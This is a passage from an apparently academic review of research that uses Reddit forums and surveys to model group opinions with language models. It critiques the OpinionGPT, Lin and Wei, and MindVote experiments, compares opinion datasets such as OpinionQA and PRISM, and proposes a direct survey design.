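Both methods did very badly, and OpinionGPT did worse, although it had been closer on single answers. On another measure, which also accounts for the size of the correlations, OpinionGPT was slightly better for pairs of questions but not for pairs of topics. Williams and colleagues suggest that training a separate set of weights for each group may have let the groups diverge in arbitrary ways.

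These correlations depend only on how the groups differ from one another, which makes them relevant to community contrasts. If the models trained on r/AskConservatives, r/AskALiberal and the other forums had differed in the same ways as the survey's groups, the correlations would have been close to 1. OpinionGPT's score of 0.09 suggests that it reproduced few of the differences between populations, even where its answers for each population were roughly right.

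However, the measure is severe. When groups barely differ, small errors can reverse a correlation, as in the example, and such a reversal counts as heavily as a mistake about questions on which groups are far apart. With only ten groups, one badly modelled group can also distort thousands of correlations. Phi-3-mini is a small model from 2024, and a stronger model trained on the same comments might do better. The result is good evidence against treating OpinionGPT as a stand-in for ten populations, but weaker evidence about the people who write in the ten groups' forums.

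### Training on Reddit to predict surveys, and the reverse

Lin and Wei tested whether Reddit data can help a model predict individuals' survey answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the community preferences they had computed from votes, then tested it on SocioBench, a 2025 benchmark for predicting how particular people answered social surveys. The fine-tuned model was more accurate than a model prompted with a person's demographic traits. Lin and Wei describe the improvement as consistent but do not quantify it in the paper's text.

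The comparison does not show why the training helped. The fine-tuned model, unlike the prompted one, had been trained to predict which answers people prefer, so it might have improved even if the training data had attached each preference to the wrong community. Lin and Wei could test this by shuffling the community descriptions and retraining the model. If the retrained model did equally well on SocioBench, the benefit would come from what Reddit users have in common.

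In another comparison, the researchers gave a model earlier statements by social media users with the same demographic traits as the survey respondent. Training on the Reddit preferences worked better on most subjects, but the statements worked better for questions about social inequality. Combining the two did not consistently work better than using either alone.

These results support the claim that Reddit votes contain useful information about how people answer surveys. They do not show that r/Conservative matches conservatives or that r/Parenting matches parents, because the training combined data from thousands of subreddits and nobody linked a survey respondent to a forum. When Lin and Wei examined "group identities", they used traits such as religion and social status.

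That analysis also shows that one group membership reveals little about a person. When a model was given only one trait, its answers matched those based on the full profile less than half the time, and the full-profile answers were usually more accurate. Even an accurate account of what parents think on average would not reliably predict the views of a particular parent who is also a Catholic and a nurse.

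*MindVote* (Mao, Tao and Wang, 2025) tested the opposite direction, using models trained on surveys to predict polls on Reddit and the Chinese site Weibo. In a poll, users vote for answers to a question, so the results are closer to shares of opinion than comment scores are. But the voters are still only the people who saw the poll and chose to answer. The table shows how close the predictions were, on a scale where 1 is perfect and predicting equal shares for all options scores 0.701.

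| Model family | General version | Version trained on surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.844 | 0.805 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.807 | 0.774 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.782 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that training on surveys harms a model's ability to predict opinion on social media. This would fit the idea that people who vote in Reddit polls differ from the public, but the comparison is unfair because the general versions had been trained to follow chat instructions, while the survey-trained versions started from models without that training. The test required step-by-step reasoning and a strict answer format, which probably favoured the chat models. The topics differed too, since the polls covered entertainment and everyday life as well as politics.

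Training on Reddit data thus appeared to improve performance on surveys, while training on survey data appeared to worsen performance on Reddit. These findings may not conflict, because in each experiment the models differed in more than the source of their opinion data.

### Asking people directly

Several datasets record the opinions of people whose country or demographic group is known, so researchers don't have to infer those opinions from forums. OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, both from 2023, are tests for language models made from existing opinion surveys. PRISM and Community Alignment contain people's reactions to answers written by models. Zhang and colleagues created Community Alignment as a training set alongside their five-country survey.

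| Dataset | Whose answers | What people answered | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (2023) | Americans in existing surveys | Fixed questions, largely about politics and society | Everyday subjects and people's reasons |
| GlobalOpinionQA (2023) | People from many countries in existing surveys | Fixed questions, which Mao and colleagues criticise as centred on the West | Questions that arise from local concerns |
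| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 people from 75 countries | Ratings of answers by language models | Enough people from most countries |
| Community Alignment (2025) | People in five countries | 233,319 comparisons of answers by language models | Groups defined by a shared interest or way of life |

Reusing an old survey costs a researcher little because somebody else has paid for the interviews, but it limits her to the questions in that survey. To choose her own questions, she has to collect new judgments, which costs far more.

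Lin and Wei compare their own dataset, CommunityBench, with these four and two others on five features, including whether a dataset covers more than 5,000 groups. Only CommunityBench has all five. The features do not include asking the people concerned for their opinions, which is the main strength of the other datasets.

Subreddits do, however, cover small groups better than surveys do. If vegans were 1% of American adults, a survey the size of Pew's would include about 50 of them, and any percentage for vegans would have a margin of error of about 14 points. A forum for vegans could supply thousands of comments in a week, including arguments about everyday problems, such as what to do when a relative cooks with butter. A model writing answers for vegans needs those arguments as well as percentages.

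Neither Williams and colleagues nor Lin and Wei surveyed any Reddit users, so their experiments cannot separate errors in modelling a forum from differences between its members and the public. A researcher could test for such differences directly by asking the same questions of a subreddit's members and a sample of the wider population with the same mix of ages, sexes and education. For r/AskConservatives, the second group would be conservatives who do not use the forum. Any remaining difference would come from self-selection and other traits the matching missed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 40%, the researcher would need about 390 people in each group.
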